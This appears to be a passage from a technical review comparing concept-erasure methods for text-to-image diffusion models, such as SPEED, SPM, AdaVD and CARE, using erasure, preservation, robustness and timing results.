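SPM's gate reduced the change to the other characters by a quarter with one target and by almost half with three. It did not weaken the erasure when Snoopy was the only target, but weakened it slightly with two or three targets. However, both linear weight edits preserved the other characters better than gated SPM did, although neither has a gate. UCE did so even without a hard constraint.

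Li and colleagues argue that comparing SPEED with the gated SPM is unfair because SPEED changes only the model's parameters, and they offer the ungated version as the fair comparison. This is reasonable for comparing weight changes, but SPM's modules were designed to work with a gate, so the ungated version is probably not the best linear edit that the same training could produce. The gated version is the right comparison for choosing a method to run on a private server. SPEED beats both versions on this benchmark, so its advantage over SPM cannot come from having a gate.

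### Which input should control the gate?

SPM computes its gate from the prompt. If the target is Snoopy and a prompt names both Snoopy and Hello Kitty, the gate opens, and the module can alter Hello Kitty too. A gate that acts on each token or each part of the picture could treat the two characters differently.

*Localized Concept Erasure for Text to Image Diffusion Models* (2025), by Lee, Lim and Chun, edits the image embeddings inside the network. Their method, GLoCE, consists of low-rank matrices and a simple gate, both derived from a few generation steps without training. It is meant to remove only the region that shows the target, even when a retained concept appears in the same picture. They report large gains over earlier methods in erasure, preservation and robustness, and say that GLoCE can extend to erasing large numbers of concepts.

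A gate on image embeddings could in principle also respond to nudity that the prompt doesn't mention. But it has to distinguish concepts by appearance, which is where two similar painting styles or two dog breeds differ least. When GLoCE erased one dog breed, images of other breeds also got worse.

### A better direction behind the same gate

AdaVD, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2025, puts a gate on each token's value in the cross-attention layers. It leaves the weights unchanged. During generation it compares each value $v$ with the target's value $t$ and, if the two are similar enough, subtracts the component of $v$ along $t$. Upman et al. keep this gate in their own method, CARE, but change the direction that the edit removes:

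$$v\;\mapsto\;v-g(v)\,\frac{d\cdot v}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\,d,\qquad d=\Big(\tfrac1M B^\top B+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t .$$

The rows of $B$ are the values of $M$ retained concepts, where $M$ is usually six. The inverse reduces the parts of $t$ that these concepts share. Comparing AdaVD with CARE therefore tests the choice of direction with the gate held fixed.

The next table combines two laboratories' tests of erasing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Both laboratories report results for SPM, so its two rows give a rough idea of how much their settings matter.

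| Method and source of the figures | CLIP score, Snoopy | FID, Mickey Mouse | FID, SpongeBob | FID, Pikachu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM, Li and colleagues | 23.7 | 31.2 | 32.0 | 19.8 |
| SPM, Upman et al. | 23.9 | 33.1 | 34.7 | 23.9 |
| SPEED, Li and colleagues | 23.5 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 16.8 |
| AdaVD, Upman et al. | 20.3 | 5.7 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| CARE, Upman et al. | 19.4 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 4.7 |

AdaVD erased Snoopy more thoroughly than SPEED and changed the other characters only about a quarter to a third as much, judging by FID. The two SPM rows differ far less, so different settings are unlikely to explain the gap between AdaVD and SPEED. This is the best evidence here that a gate can outperform a null-space edit, at least for a single target. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the gate, because AdaVD also edits values instead of weights and deletes the target without redirecting it.

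Changing the direction helped further in most cases, so the linear geometry of the retained concepts remains important even with a gate. Upman et al. erased three styles and three celebrities one at a time and measured the FID of four retained concepts each time. CARE had a lower FID than AdaVD in 22 of the 24 measurements. For example, after erasing Bruce Lee, the FID for Tom Cruise was 5.9 with CARE and 13.1 with AdaVD, and CARE's erasure was also stronger.

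However, the detailed results for cartoon characters contradict each other. After CARE erased Snoopy, SpongeBob's CLIP score reportedly fell from 27.3 to 22.7, more than half the drop one would expect from erasing SpongeBob himself. Yet his FID was only 7.4, which suggests that the pictures barely changed. After CARE erased both Snoopy and Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob's CLIP score was 27.2. At least some of the scores for erasing Snoopy alone are probably wrong. The celebrity results do not have this problem, since the retained celebrities' CLIP scores stayed within 0.2 points of the unedited model's.

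As $\gamma$ approaches zero, $d$ points increasingly along the part of $t$ that lies outside the span of the retained values. In the limit, the edit leaves every value in that span unchanged, as a null-space edit would. But it can remove at most the outside part of the target, even if that part is only 30 percent as long as $t$. Whatever the target shares with the retained concepts stays in place. A gate cannot overcome this form of linear overlap because it only controls where the edit acts.

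Upman et al. saw the effect when they varied $\gamma$. They give these results for Bruce Lee, with Tom Cruise as the retained concept, and for Melania Trump, with Anne Hathaway:

| $\gamma$ | CLIP score, Bruce Lee | FID, Tom Cruise | CLIP score, Melania Trump | FID, Anne Hathaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30.0 | 4.1 | 29.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.10 | 30.0 | 4.4 | 29.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.20 | 17.2 | 6.5 | 21.6 | 5.1 |
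| 0.50 | 17.3 | 7.6 | 21.2 | 5.6 |
| 1.00 | 17.7 | 10.1 | 21.0 | 5.3 |
| AdaVD (no limit on $\gamma$) | 19.0 | 11.7 | 22.3 | 6.9 |

In this test, $\gamma$ behaved more like a switch than the continuous dial between erasure and preservation that the paper describes. Up to 0.10, the edit hardly erased either celebrity. From 0.20 onwards it erased both, and higher values mainly affected preservation. The recommended setting for celebrities and styles, 0.20, is close to the point where erasure fails, so an engineer would need to check it for each new target.

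The choice of retained concepts also mattered. When Upman et al. filled the bank with people related to Bruce Lee, his CLIP score after erasure rose from 17.2 to 22.9, as expected if those people share much of his direction. The FID for Tom Cruise also rose, from 6.5 to 10.0, which overlap does not explain. Changing the bank's size from two to ten concepts made little difference.

Upman et al. call Melania Trump "highly entangled" with the retained identities, but they do not compare linear and nonlinear classifiers, and the shared directions they describe are a linear overlap. The results also provide little evidence about mass erasure, because these tests erased at most three concepts together. Even with two or three targets, CARE erased Mickey Mouse less well than AdaVD, with a CLIP score of 22.6 against about 19.8. Like SPM, CARE handles several targets by adding up the gated changes,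 although engineers can first make the directions perpendicular to avoid removing the same part twice.

*RASteer* (2026) applies a similar idea to the network's activations. It takes the average difference between activations for prompts with and without the target, removes the part of this direction that aligns with retained concepts, and adjusts the strength of the edit according to how much the two overlap. The paper's stated reason is that ordinary steering also changes activations for retained concepts when they align with the target.

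### When the weights are public

A single weight matrix cannot reproduce a nonlinear gate, so the gate has to remain a separate component. Li and colleagues object that external modules and changes to the sampling process are "fragile in open-source settings", citing methods that include AdaVD, which some of them had helped to develop. Anyone who runs the model can delete the gated component, which restores the original model exactly if the method never changed the weights. An edited weight matrix has no separate component to delete.

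The objection matters only when a company publishes the edited model and not the original. It doesn't apply to a model on a private server, where users can change only the prompt. It also matters little for Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the original weights are already public.

Li and colleagues also tested how well nudity erasure withstands attacks. MMA and Ring-A-Bell are sets of adversarial prompts that don't require access to the model's weights, while UnlearnDiff assumes full access. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

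| Method | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 38 | 39 | 80 |
| SPEED | 24 | 20 | 75 |
| SPEED with extra rounds | 1 | 0 | 45 |
| Concept Pinpoint Eraser | 1 | 0 | – |
| Receler | 7 | 1 | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 0 | 21 |

Extra rounds of linear editing made SPEED as resistant to the first two attacks as Concept Pinpoint Eraser, so resisting them does not require a gate. The paper marks Concept Pinpoint Eraser and Receler as unable to defend against attackers with full access, because both depend on additional modules, but it gives no measurements for either method. It marks UCE as able to defend, although 80 percent of the attacks on it succeeded. The mark evidently means only that an attacker cannot simply detach the edit.

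### Cost before and during generation

Weight edits and gated edits incur their costs at different times. A weight edit takes time once and then adds nothing to generation, because the matrices keep their size. A gated edit has to compare the input with the target for every picture. Upman et al. reproduce timings from the AdaVD paper for ten erased concepts on one graphics processor:

| Method | Preparation and training (seconds) | Each picture (seconds) |
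|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 10,410 | 0.9 |
| MACE | 535 | 0.9 |
| SPM | 72,850 | 1.7 |
| AdaVD | 4 | 1.8 |

AdaVD needs almost no preparation but takes twice as long per picture as MACE, so MACE takes less total time after about 590 pictures. CARE takes 1.2 seconds to prepare its retained concepts and adds 0.7 percent to the time per picture. SPM's 20 hours are spent on training, which gating itself does not require.

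SPEED needs about as little preparation time as AdaVD and adds no time per picture, so it takes less total time from the first picture onward if the two laboratories' hardware was comparable. The two papers' timings for other methods are not directly comparable. The AdaVD paper lists 232 seconds for training MACE and 1,120 for Concept Ablation, close to the totals that Li and colleagues give, but it adds 303 and 9,290 seconds respectively for preparing data. Li and colleagues seem to have left out that preparation, in which case SPEED's speed advantage over these two methods is even larger than they claim.
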